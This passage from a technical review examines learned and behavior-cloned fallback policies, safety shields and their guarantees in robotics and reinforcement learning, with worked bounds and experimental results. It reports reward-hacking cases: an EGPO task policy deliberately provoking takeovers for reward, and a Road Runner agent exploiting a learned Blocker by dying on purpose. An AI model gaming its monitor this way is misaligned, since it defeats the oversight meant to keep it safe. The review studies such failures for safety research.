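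A manipulator also cannot always end its plan by holding still. *Physical AI* notes that a robot carrying a full mug has to put it down somewhere, which requires a suitable surface and a clear way to reach it. If a robot freezes after jamming a plug into a socket, it keeps pressing on the plug. A cloned fallback's plans are therefore hardest to check in the same cases where using one is most attractive.

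*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial exception, PACS, a shield for cloned policies that work from camera images and joint angles. The clone outputs a sequence of arm movements. PACS computes a path from them and adds a stop along it. Up to a thousand times per second, it computes everywhere the robot and nearby moving objects could be before the robot has stopped. If they could touch, the robot carries out the last stop that passed the check. In tasks that permit contact, the robot may touch a person as long as its kinetic energy is too low to injure them.

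PACS is a narrower exception than it looks because it needs measurements of where the objects are, separate from the clone's cameras and with a known maximum error, as well as limits on how fast the objects can move. Its fallback is also a rule, since the clone chooses the path and PACS only brakes along it. Staying on that path does help the clone afterwards. In three simulated tasks, PACS averaged success rates of 69% and 72% under two different contact rules. A filter that steered the arm away from objects averaged 4%, apparently because it pushed the clone into out-of-distribution states. An unshielded controller reached 91%.

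When images are the only source of information, designers can train the monitor too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study monitors that work on a *latent*, a network's compressed description of the image. They run the backup policy after each recorded action, note whether it recovers, and train a classifier to predict the outcome. If the compression discards the position of an obstacle, a safe and an unsafe situation can produce the same latent, and the classifier must then accept both or refuse both. Setting the acceptance threshold on unsafe cases held back from training can keep the probability that an unsafe action passes at or below a chosen limit, provided that the held-back cases are representative of those in use. This limit replaces the safety theorem's requirement that the monitor never accept an unsafe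 plan.

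## The view that a bounded error rate is guarantee enough

Designers who can accept a monitor that passes an unsafe action with some small probability might accept a cloned fallback policy on the same terms. On this view, they need to show only that the clone is rarely wrong and work out how often the shielded system can fail as a result, without proving that the clone always brakes correctly. The idea has some appeal, since aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours is also a rate, and a proof that a controller is safe is only as reliable as the model it uses.

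### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, derived a guarantee of this kind for a simulated car. Their method, EGPO, trains a task policy by reinforcement learning while a second policy, the expert, stands by. The expert is the fallback policy, and the monitor also relies on it. Let E(a|s) be the probability that the expert would take action a in state s, or the probability density if actions are continuous, like steering angles. The shield executes the task policy's action a if

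E(a|s) ≥ η,

and otherwise executes an action drawn from the expert's own distribution. The designer chooses the threshold η. The task policy may therefore do anything that the expert would have been reasonably likely to do.

The guarantee assumes that *in every state*, the expert's action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most ε. It limits the expected number of discounted failures,

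V = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(sₜ, aₜ)],

where I equals 1 if the action leads to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less. The theorem states that

V ≤ ε/(1−γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK′/(1−γ)).

K′ is the size of the largest set of actions that pass the check in any one state. A higher η shrinks the set and lowers the bound.

With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 and K′ = 0.1, the bound would be 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 discounted failures if the expert always drove. For the shielded car, this is multiplied by the bracket, which equals 1 + 2 + 9.9 = 12.9, so the bound is 1.29 discounted failures.

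The proof in the appendix starts from the expert driving alone and adds the harm that the task policy's accepted actions could do:

1. The expert alone fails with probability at most ε per step, which gives ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), or 0.1.
2. An accepted action may be unsafe immediately. The expert gives every accepted action a density of at least η, and its unsafe actions have a total probability of at most ε. The unsafe part of the accepted set therefore has size at most ε/η, or 0.002.
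3. An accepted action may instead lead to a state from which the expert does worse. The expert's count from any state is at most ε/(1−γ), so this adds at most γεK′/(1−γ), or 0.0099.
4. The harm in steps 2 and 3 can recur throughout the run, so the proof multiplies both by 1/(1−γ) = 100. They become 0.2 and 0.99, and the total is 1.29.

The formula in the main text matches this derivation, but steps 2 and 3 also assume that the task policy's density never exceeds 1. With K′ = 0.1, this assumption means that at most a tenth of the policy's proposals can pass the check, so the expert drives at least nine-tenths of the time. A task policy that has learned to make acceptable proposals will concentrate its density on them and violate the assumption. If its density can reach 10, the same argument gives a bound of 12. With a finite list of actions, probabilities cannot exceed 1, but K′ is then the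 number of accepted actions, so the formula gives at least 10.2 if any action passes.

Even a bound of 1.29 provides little assurance of safety. If a run ends at the first crash, V cannot exceed 1 however badly the car drives, so the bound rules nothing out. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require an expert that acts unsafely at most once in 129,000 steps, or about 3.6 hours at ten steps per second, whereas an ε of 0.001 allows an unsafe action every 100 seconds.

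### How the method performed

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. They trained on 100 scenes and tested on 50 others. Their expert came from a long run of reinforcement learning rather than cloning, with a limit on crashes, a doubled crash penalty and further penalties for dangerous actions. Even so, it reached its destination on only 86% of test trips and averaged 1.26 crashes per trip.

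The shielded car had almost no crashes during training, fewer than the expert had when driving alone and far fewer than the theorem's upper bound. The trained task policy, tested without the shield, completed 85% of trips and averaged 0.56 crashes. Peng and colleagues also tried two weaker experts, which completed 60% and 30% of trips. Crashes during training were more frequent with weaker experts, as the bound would suggest.

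They also trained clones, but only for comparison. One learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving and averaged 0.13 crashes per trip, about a tenth of the expert's figure. It did this by driving at 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the EGPO policy, and completed only 57% of its trips. Another learned from 15,000 steps of a person driving on a single map. The person completed 95% of trips, but the clone completed none and averaged 0.99 safety violations per trip. A clone's error rate can evidently be much higher or lower than that of the driver it copies.

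EGPO also penalizes the task policy for causing takeovers. When Peng and colleagues removed this penalty, the policy learned to drive straight at the edge of the road so that the expert would take over and collect the reward for it. It never completed a trip when tested without the expert. A task policy can therefore learn to seek out states in which the fallback has to perform well.

### Why the rate must hold in every state

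The proof applies the error bound ε to each state separately. Step 1 requires the bound to hold at every state where a takeover might begin, and step 2 requires it at every state where the task policy proposes an action. But behavior cloning limits only the average error over states the experts visited.

The clone in the earlier example matches its driver perfectly except in one 25-frame emergency stop, where it doesn't brake. A state counts as unsafe here once a crash is unavoidable. If the recordings cover 100 hours instead of one, and the driver began braking at the last possible moment, the clone is unsafe in 25 of 3.6 million recorded states, an average rate of about 0.000007. With the same γ, η and K′ as before, the formula gives a bound of 0.009 discounted failures.

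Suppose a task policy drives at an obstacle and reaches the last braking point after ten steps. The clone would hold its speed there, so it gives that action a high probability, and the monitor lets the task policy hold its speed too. If the monitor rejected the proposal, the clone would take over and hold its speed anyway. The failure counts for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, a hundred times the supposed bound. More hours of ordinary driving would lower the average error without changing what happens at the obstacle.

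For this clone, the only value of ε that holds in every state is 1. The formula then gives 1,290, even though a car that failed at every step would score only 100. An average error rate would be informative if the shielded car entered emergencies as rarely as the experts did, but shields are used because the task policy may drive differently from the experts.

Testing cannot easily establish the missing assumption. A tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. Those trials would cover only one state, and a car has infinitely many. A designer could group similar states and test each group, but would then have to show that the clone behaves consistently within each group. Testing by group can miss exceptions such as a brief lapse in braking.

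### Intervening by estimated value

EGPO also depends on the expert being good at the task. If the fallback always stays behind slow vehicles, it gives overtaking a low probability, and the shield blocks the maneuver even when it is safe. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, therefore changed the monitor. Let G(s) be the expected return, or total discounted reward, if the fallback drives from state s onwards. Let G(s, a) be the expected return if the car first executes a and the fallback drives afterwards. The fallback takes over when

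G(s) − average of G(s, a) > τ,

where the average is over the actions the task policy might choose and τ is a threshold. The task policy may now differ from the fallback as long as its choice would not lose much reward.

Each permitted action loses at most τ relative to the fallback, so the shielded system's expected return is at least the fallback's minus τ/(1−γ). In the experiments, τ = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, so the bound allows a loss of 120 points. This is a loose guarantee, since reaching the destination earned a bonus of 20.

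To cover accidents, Xue and colleagues subtract w points for each safety violation. Write C for the expected discounted number of violations and J for the expected return before this subtraction. Their result then implies

C(shielded) ≤ C(fallback) + τ/(w(1−γ)) + [J(shielded) − J(fallback)]/w.

The safety guarantee is described as unaffected by the teacher's performance, but the first term of the bound is the fallback's number of violations. The last term allows more violations as the shielded system earns more reward, so if the system gains w points by arriving sooner, the bound permits one additional crash.

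If the fallback is a clone, a designer could estimate C(fallback), an average over the clone's own driving, by letting it drive in a simulator. However, the theorem assumes that the monitor has the exact value of G in every state the task policy reaches, so the demanding assumption is now about the value estimate rather than the fallback. Xue and colleagues estimate G with ten neural networks, initially trained on 50,000 steps of the fallback driving with added noise. The fallback also takes over when the networks' estimates differ widely, which suggests that the state is unlike those in their training data. The state may be unlike those in a cloned fallback's training data too.

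In MetaDrive, the method performed similarly with fallbacks of high, medium and low quality, and caused fewer violations during training than EGPO. Xue and colleagues also used a behavior-cloned fallback, and the trained task policy outperformed it. EGPO did very badly with a fallback trained by soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning method. This fallback varied its actions little, so it gave most of the task policy's proposals a low probability and took over too often. A clone that concentrates its probability on a few actions could cause the same problem.

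### Falling back where data are scarce

Another line of work builds the fallback into the policy before deployment, instead of switching to it during operation. *Safe policy improvement* aims to train a better policy from a fixed set of records produced by an existing policy, called the baseline, without further experiments. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced a rule for doing this, known as SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. If the records contain an action in a given state fewer than N times, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times in that state.

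Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and the actions appear in the records 30, 18 and 2 times. With N = 5, the third action keeps its probability of 0.04. If the second looks better than the first, it gets the remaining 0.96. An ordinary algorithm might have switched entirely to the third action because it happened to turn out well both times. Laroche and colleagues found that such errors made ordinary reinforcement learning produce disastrous policies fairly often, even from large datasets.

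Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. Here ζ is

(4G_max/(1−γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ))

minus the improvement that the records predict. G_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. One of their test problems was a grid with 25 cells and four moves, where returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the expression equals 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each move in each cell. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested guarantees of this type and likewise concluded that they need huge amounts of data to be useful in practice.

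The rule often works well with far less data than the theorem requires, but it assumes access to the baseline policy, which is a problem if the records come from people. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replaced the baseline with a clone. When the set of states is finite, the clone takes each action in a state as often as it was taken there in the records. If a state never occurs in the records, the clone chooses an action at random.

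Simão and colleagues prove that using the clone adds at most

(2R_max/(1−γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2n))

to ζ and lowers the confidence by 2δ′. R_max is the largest reward in one step, and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The number of individual steps doesn't appear, because steps within a trajectory depend on one another, and a few long recordings may all show much the same thing. The term shrinks as n grows, but slowly. For 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, it is still about 16 with 2,000 trajectories.

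They also tested neural clones on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. A flight that exceeds the speed limit scores −1. Otherwise, the score ranges from −1 to 10 depending on how close the helicopter is to the far corner when it leaves the permitted area. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of two sizes and counted how often the resulting policy beat the original baseline's average.

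| Policy | Mean score, 3,000 steps | Beat the baseline | Mean score, 10,000 steps | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| Neural clone alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB with original baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with neural clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB with neural clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
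| Reinforcement learning without a fallback | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

The clone was clearly worse than the policy it copied, but falling back on it was much better than having no fallback. With 10,000 recorded steps, the clone worked almost as well as the original as a fallback. With 3,000 steps, the gap was much larger, and SPIBB with the clone beat the baseline in little more than half of the runs.

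Soft-SPIBB gave the best results with a neural clone. The algorithm, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), allows small changes even to actions with little data, with a limit that tightens as the uncertainty grows. Its main guarantee assumes that uncertainty about the next state and action is, on average, not much greater than uncertainty about the current ones. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a very simple case. If one state leads to n others with equal probability, each of those receives about 1/n of the visits, so the uncertainty there is about √n times as large. With enough successor states, it exceeds any limit the proof allows. The original algorithm's good results still stand, but that theorem does not support them. Scholl and colleagues then developed a modified version that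 they could prove safe.

### Average return and accidents

In all of these theorems, "safe" means that the expected return is not much lower than the baseline's. A policy can meet this standard and still fail often. On the helicopter task, a policy that scored 10 on 30% of its flights and broke the speed limit on the other 70% would average 2.3, slightly more than the baseline's 2.27. A larger penalty for speeding would lower this policy's average, but the guarantee would still apply only to the average return.

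Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection and add a shield computed from the records. For each possible transition, they calculate a range that probably contains its true probability. They then use the worst probabilities within these ranges to calculate how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state before the system reaches its target. If this risk exceeds a threshold θ, the shield removes the action from both the new policy and the baseline it falls back on, so even a cloned fallback has to pass a safety test.

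All four test problems used a baseline estimated from data. The largest was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the agent had to avoid two ghosts. In this maze, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better on average than all the runs without it, at every dataset size.

The method requires a finite set of states, a list of the unsafe ones and knowledge of which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. Its guarantee is also weaker over a whole run than θ might suggest, because the calculation assumes that the safest available actions will follow and it ignores risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, the value used in three of the four problems, the shield could allow an action with a 19% chance of immediate failure as long as a safe course remained afterwards. It could allow a policy to take such a risk five times in a row, with a total failure probability of about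 65%.

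## The view that a learned fallback is worth having without a guarantee

A robot learning to insert a USB plug from camera images meets almost none of the conditions these guarantees require. *Recovery RL* argues that it is often impossible to describe the dynamics and constraints exactly when the inputs are images. The robot will still have accidents while it learns, so some researchers judge a learned fallback by whether it makes accidents rarer.

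The strength of this argument depends on how serious an accident would be. Halving the number of toppled block stacks saves an operator a lot of time, but a car that crashes half as often as an untrained agent is still unusable. *SafeExplorer* claims only to reduce falls during training, not to eliminate them or to replace emergency stops or human supervision. Most of the experiments also test the monitor, so it is less clear than the headline results suggest that the fallback itself prevents the accidents.

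### A network that copied a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games. At each step, the person could block the agent's proposed action, substitute a safe one and give the agent a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a cloned monitor, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. This network then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

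The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, even with a Pong agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000 but did not stop entirely.

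The fallback was much simpler than the monitor. In Pong, the substitute action was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it proposed something the Blocker accepted. Saunders and colleagues suggested training a network to imitate the person's substitutes as well, but did not test this. Their games would have been an easy test, because a player can avoid all the catastrophes they used at the last moment. A car travelling at 20 m/s, by contrast, needs a fallback that brakes correctly for 25 steps in a row.

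Penalties alone worked less well than blocking, because agents that received large penalties but were free to act never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was mainly due to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The shield therefore had to stay on permanently.

A low accident count can also be temporary. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths in Road Runner stayed rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned that it could earn more points by waiting in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which let it replay part of the easy first level. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the rate without a shield. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the network, which cut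 the death rate by a factor of 20.

They also estimated how much human time the method needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, and needed to label about 120 catastrophes, which comes to 0.8×166×120 seconds, or 4.4 hours. An agent that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. This is a good reason to create near-failures on purpose, as later projects do.

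### Recovery over many steps

Recovery RL uses a fallback that can stay in control for as long as the danger lasts. Its monitor is a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after a proposed action. The fallback takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold. The critic and the fallback first learn from recordings that include violations, then keep learning during operation.

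On a physical robot avoiding obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations about three times as efficiently as the next best method. Recovery RL learns its fallback by reinforcement learning, so this result supports learned fallbacks in general but provides little evidence about cloned ones.

### SEVI

Shithil and Liu apply the same arrangement to a fallback trained partly by cloning. Safety critics may assign a low risk to an action merely because their training data contained few similar actions, so SEVI's critic estimates its own uncertainty as well as the risk.

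For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The estimated risk is m converted to a probability, and the uncertainty is

β/(ν(α − 1)).

A larger ν means more evidence supports the risk estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 if ν = 1 but only 0.05 if ν = 10. On the USB task, the fallback takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, so with ν = 1 it would take over however low the estimated risk. Shithil and Liu chose these thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. To check that the uncertainty reflects a lack of data, they trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 failures from one area of the motherboard, and the uncertainty there fell as the number of failures grew.

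The fallback learns from 150 remote-controlled recoveries for each of two simulated tasks and 200 for the USB task. These recordings start near failure, so they cover states that call for recovery, which *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* points out are rare in ordinary demonstrations. The recordings may still conflict if operators back a jammed plug out in different directions. The TD3+BC algorithm combines the cloning objective with the reward for low predicted risk.

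The predicted risk comes from the same critic that triggers interventions, so one error can affect both the monitor and the fallback. If the critic underestimates the danger of pushing sideways, the monitor may allow that action and the fallback may learn to choose it. The cloning objective limits this problem as long as the operators did not push sideways themselves.

In the USB task, an unsafe event was excessive contact force or entry into a forbidden area above the motherboard. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions on a real robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy.

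| Method | Learned fallback | Unsafe events | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations, no shield | No | 37 | 70% |
| Conventional risk-only critic | Yes | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | Yes | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | Yes | 15 | 83% |

With SEVI, the robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, compared with about every three minutes without a shield. It also learned the task better. Unsafe events fell less in the simulated tasks. When the robot had to pull the middle block from a stack, they fell from 270 without a shield to 154, and success rose from 67% to 81%. In the task of carrying a nut to a peg, they fell from 450 to 310, and success rose from 52% to 67%.

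The monitor was considerably less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. In the usual USB setup, it flagged 82% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 14% of safe ones. After the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it flagged only 57% of unsafe runs and 9% of safe ones. This is surprising, because a monitor that responds to uncertainty should intervene more often in unfamiliar scenes. It still did better than a group of five critics, whose disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty. That group flagged 43% of unsafe runs in the changed scenes. Shithil and Liu tested these changes separately from online learning, so the figure of 15 unsafe events does not show how well the shield works after such a change.

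The results also do not show how good the fallback is. Every method with a fallback used the same trained recovery policy, so the drop from 35 events to 15 is evidence for a better monitor. The comparison with no shield changes both the monitor and the fallback, and a penalty with no fallback did almost as well as the conventional critic with one. Shithil and Liu also tested two recovery behaviors. The full monitor allowed 16 unsafe events with the one that backs away from unintended contact and 15 with the one that escapes when stuck. Neither test compared the learned policy with a simple rule or a pure clone.

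### Experiments that change the fallback

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a cloned fallback. Its recovery policy was trained first by behavior cloning on recordings of recoveries, then by reinforcement learning on recorded data. The monitor uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next few states and whether they violate a constraint. In one experiment, the researchers kept this monitor but replaced the recovery policy with a planner. The planner sampled many action sequences, discarded those the world model predicted to be unsafe, and chose the remaining one with the highest expected reward.

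The learned fallback had fewer failures than the planner on all four simulated tasks. The difference was largest when the robot had to kick a ball into a goal without letting it leave the field. On that task, the learned fallback had 879 failed episodes in a million steps and the planner had 2,023. On the other tasks, the learned fallback had 10% to 14% fewer failures, and on one of these the results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance. The planner chose among supposedly safe plans by task reward, which may have kept it closer to danger than a policy trained only to recover.

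This is evidence that copied recoveries can work better than planning with an imperfect model. However, the recoveries in simulation came from a hand-written script, and the researchers did not test that script as the fallback. They used human demonstrations on a real robot arm, where the complete system reduced failures by 73.1% compared with learning without a shield. That experiment again changed the monitor and fallback together. People needed only 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all the data, including deliberate failures for training the monitor.

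Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why interventions can improve learning. Let p be the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ the minimum average advantage of safe actions over risky ones, and ε the fallback's failure rate. Replacing risky actions then improves the policy update by at least pδ(1 − ε), minus an error term proportional to ε. The result is about task reward rather than the number of accidents. Like EGPO's bound, it requires the fallback's failure rate to hold in every state.

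SafeExplorer has the clearest test of how much the fallback matters. Its fallbacks learned by reinforcement learning instead of cloning, but the experiment could use any kind of fallback. The researchers let a simulated two-legged walker train on its own and saved 200 states in which it had just started to lose its balance. Without help, the walker fell within about 20 steps in 88% to 97% of such states. The *catch rate* is the share of these states from which a fallback returns the walker to the safe region. The researchers then trained new task policies for eight million steps each, using the same monitor with different fallbacks.

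| Fallback | Falls during training | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

The best fallback cut falls by almost three-quarters, but the other two caused about three times as many falls as having no fallback. A policy that rescues 72% of nearly hopeless situations can still be worse than nothing because the shield also changes how often those situations arise. If the fallback takes over every k steps and fails in a fraction m of takeovers, the walker falls every k/m steps. With the 72% fallback, it fell every 67 steps. If nearly all falls happened during takeovers and the catch rate stayed the same during training, that fallback took over about every 19 steps. The same calculation gives a takeover every 25 steps for the best fallback and every 29 for the worst.

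Without a shield, the walker fell once every 211 steps on average, because it gradually learned to balance. By a rough estimate, a fallback that takes over every 25 steps has to fail in less than about 12% of takeovers to be better than no shield, so one that usually works may not be good enough. With the weaker fallbacks, the walker hardly learned its task, so it kept losing its balance.

SafeExplorer recommends measuring the catch rate before training the task policy, because a fallback's training reward did not predict how well it would work. The same test would suit a cloned fallback. SEVI's published results include no catch rate, so they don't show whether its fallback is excellent or only just good enough.

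The accidents needed to obtain a fallback also count. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, SafeExplorer reduced falls during task learning from 37,600 to 866, but the fallback had already fallen 17,723 times during its own training. With those falls included, the reduction is only about twofold for a single training run. Further runs can reuse the fallback, so the reduction reaches 29-fold over 40 runs. Cloning a fallback from demonstrations can involve far fewer accidents, although people still have to bring the robot close to failure.

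### When to return control

A fallback that keeps control too long can prevent the task policy from learning, while one that returns it too soon may have to take over again immediately. SEVI returns control as soon as the task policy proposes an action that passes both thresholds. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that this can cause repeated switching near a failure, especially early in training.

SafeExplorer uses takeovers to improve the task policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates assume that this policy chose every action, which is false whenever the fallback was in control. SafeExplorer therefore leaves the fallback's actions out of the main update but keeps their consequences in the total reward. It separately trains the task policy to imitate the fallback, using only takeovers that ended safely. On Ant, where the fallback was least reliable, it recovered from 91% of the states in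 which it took over when the task policy imitated it, and from 70% when the task policy did not, in one run of each version.

Ant no longer needed takeovers by the end of training, but on a simulated Unitree Go1 robot the fallback still controlled about 5% of steps. The walker depended on the fallback more heavily, and its reward fell from 636 to 260 when the researchers switched off the best fallback after training. A low accident rate with the shield on therefore does not mean that the shield is safe to remove.

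In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to choose what controls the robot arm: the task policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, or a program that combines movements such as reaching and gripping. The network is trained on the task reward minus a penalty for using either form of help. A very effective helper could keep the network from learning that the task policy has improved, so the system regularly reserves periods for the task policy to act alone. These periods grow longer after repeated success and shorter after unsafe behavior.

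On a ring-moving task, the task policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. Across five real-robot tasks, people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of training steps. But human and other interventions together took up 56% of steps, and automated help accounted for most of the non-human ones. The network's reward contains no term for accidents, and a person could still stop the robot, so these results are more about efficient learning than safety.

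An earlier version, UniIntervene, used a recovery policy trained in advance and needed human control for 18.84% of steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that this fixed policy did not cover all the failures the changing task policy produced. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training the recovery policy on new experience from four robot stations, while a coding agent coordinates recoveries and asks people for help when necessary. Success rises and human intervention falls over successive rounds. But each round also produces a new fallback, so a catch rate measured for the old one may no longer apply.

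## Do small copying errors add up during a takeover?

Measuring a catch rate requires many near-failures, because it describes whole takeovers. Developers usually have only the clone's test error, which describes single actions. How well that error predicts the outcome of a takeover depends on whether small mistakes add up.

Small copying errors sometimes add up. A clone that brakes 1% too gently throughout a stop from 20 m/s needs 25.25 m instead of 25 m, which is harmless if the shield leaves half a meter to spare. But suppose the recorded drivers always began to brake 35 m from an obstacle, and the clone begins three steps late, when the car is 29 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. The car could still stop, but every recorded driver had slowed down by that point, so the network has no example to follow. If its next action is also poor, the car reaches a state even less like the recordings,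 a process called compounding error.

### The classic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding can make the cost of a clone's mistakes grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a takeover lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step the car spends off the road. Let ε be the average probability per step that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. If both policies are deterministic, the bound follows in three steps:

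1. Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate at that step in the expert's states.
2. After the mistake, the clone may be anywhere. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, so a first mistake at step t costs at most T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
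3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The error rates add up to εT, so the bound is εT².

If the clone returned to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the cost would be only εT. With ε = 0.001, the two formulas give:

| Steps in the takeover | Each mistake costs one step (εT) | Worst case (εT²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
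| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

The worst case can occur. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps can mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake leaves the car in a ditch for all 100 steps, the expected number of steps in the ditch is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the error rate is instead 0.001 at every step, the bound on this number is about half as large.

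For a shield, the main question is usually whether an accident happens at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the classic bound in the more general form RTε, where R is the largest total penalty possible in a run. A crash that ends the run counts only once, so R = 1 and the bound falls to εT. With ε = 0.001, the clone adds at most one percentage point to the crash probability in a ten-step takeover, 2.5 points in a 25-step emergency stop and ten points in a 100-step takeover.

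Whether short takeovers are safer depends on the kind of harm. For crashes, 100 takeovers of 10 steps have the same total bound as 10 takeovers of 100 steps. But if harm builds up with every step, as when a robot keeps pressing on a jammed plug, the total bound is 10 for the short takeovers and 100 for the long ones. Both calculations assume that takeovers begin in states like those in the recordings, but a shield does not ensure this.

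### When length stops mattering

The classic bound treats the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how the total error depends on the number of complete expert runs, n, that a clone learns from. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability the clone gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's extra cost is at most

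8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training can choose from. T does not appear.

The proof bounds the probability that the clone and the expert differ at least once in a whole run, rather than at a single step. This probability is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first difference. The error measured on the expert's runs is therefore no larger on the clone's own runs.

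With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the bound is 140/n. About 14,000 recorded takeovers would bring it down to 0.01, whether each lasted ten steps or a hundred. A network with just 1,000 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that, by the same formula, reaching 0.01 would take 8.9 million recordings. Networks often learn from far less data than such counts suggest, so the useful part of the result is that the bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in a takeover.

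The result has four main conditions, and a cloned fallback meets some of them more easily than others:

- **The total cost has a limit that does not depend on T.** This is true if the cost is a single crash.
- **The clone uses the same weights at every step.** Ordinary networks do.
- **The expert is deterministic.** A computed controller usually is, but people are not. With a random expert, the error may shrink only with the square root of n, so cutting it tenfold can take a hundred times as many recordings.
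- **One of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly.** This is the hardest condition to check. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate ε₀, the guarantee for cloning that simply counts mistakes includes a term RTε₀, which more recordings cannot remove. A length-free bound for the logarithmic loss survives only under a stricter measure of how close the best candidate is.

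Foster and colleagues met the last condition in their experiments by giving the clone the same architecture as the expert network. The gap between clone and expert did not grow with task length for a simulated walker or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. A longer recovery may likewise be harder to copy because it involves more kinds of situations, even if single mistakes do not compound.

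### Continuous actions

The length-free result requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible when the choice is between a few turn commands, but a clone that should brake at 8 m/s² will brake at 7.98 or 8.01. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the clone almost never matches the expert exactly. Whether small errors add up then depends on how the system responds to slightly wrong actions.

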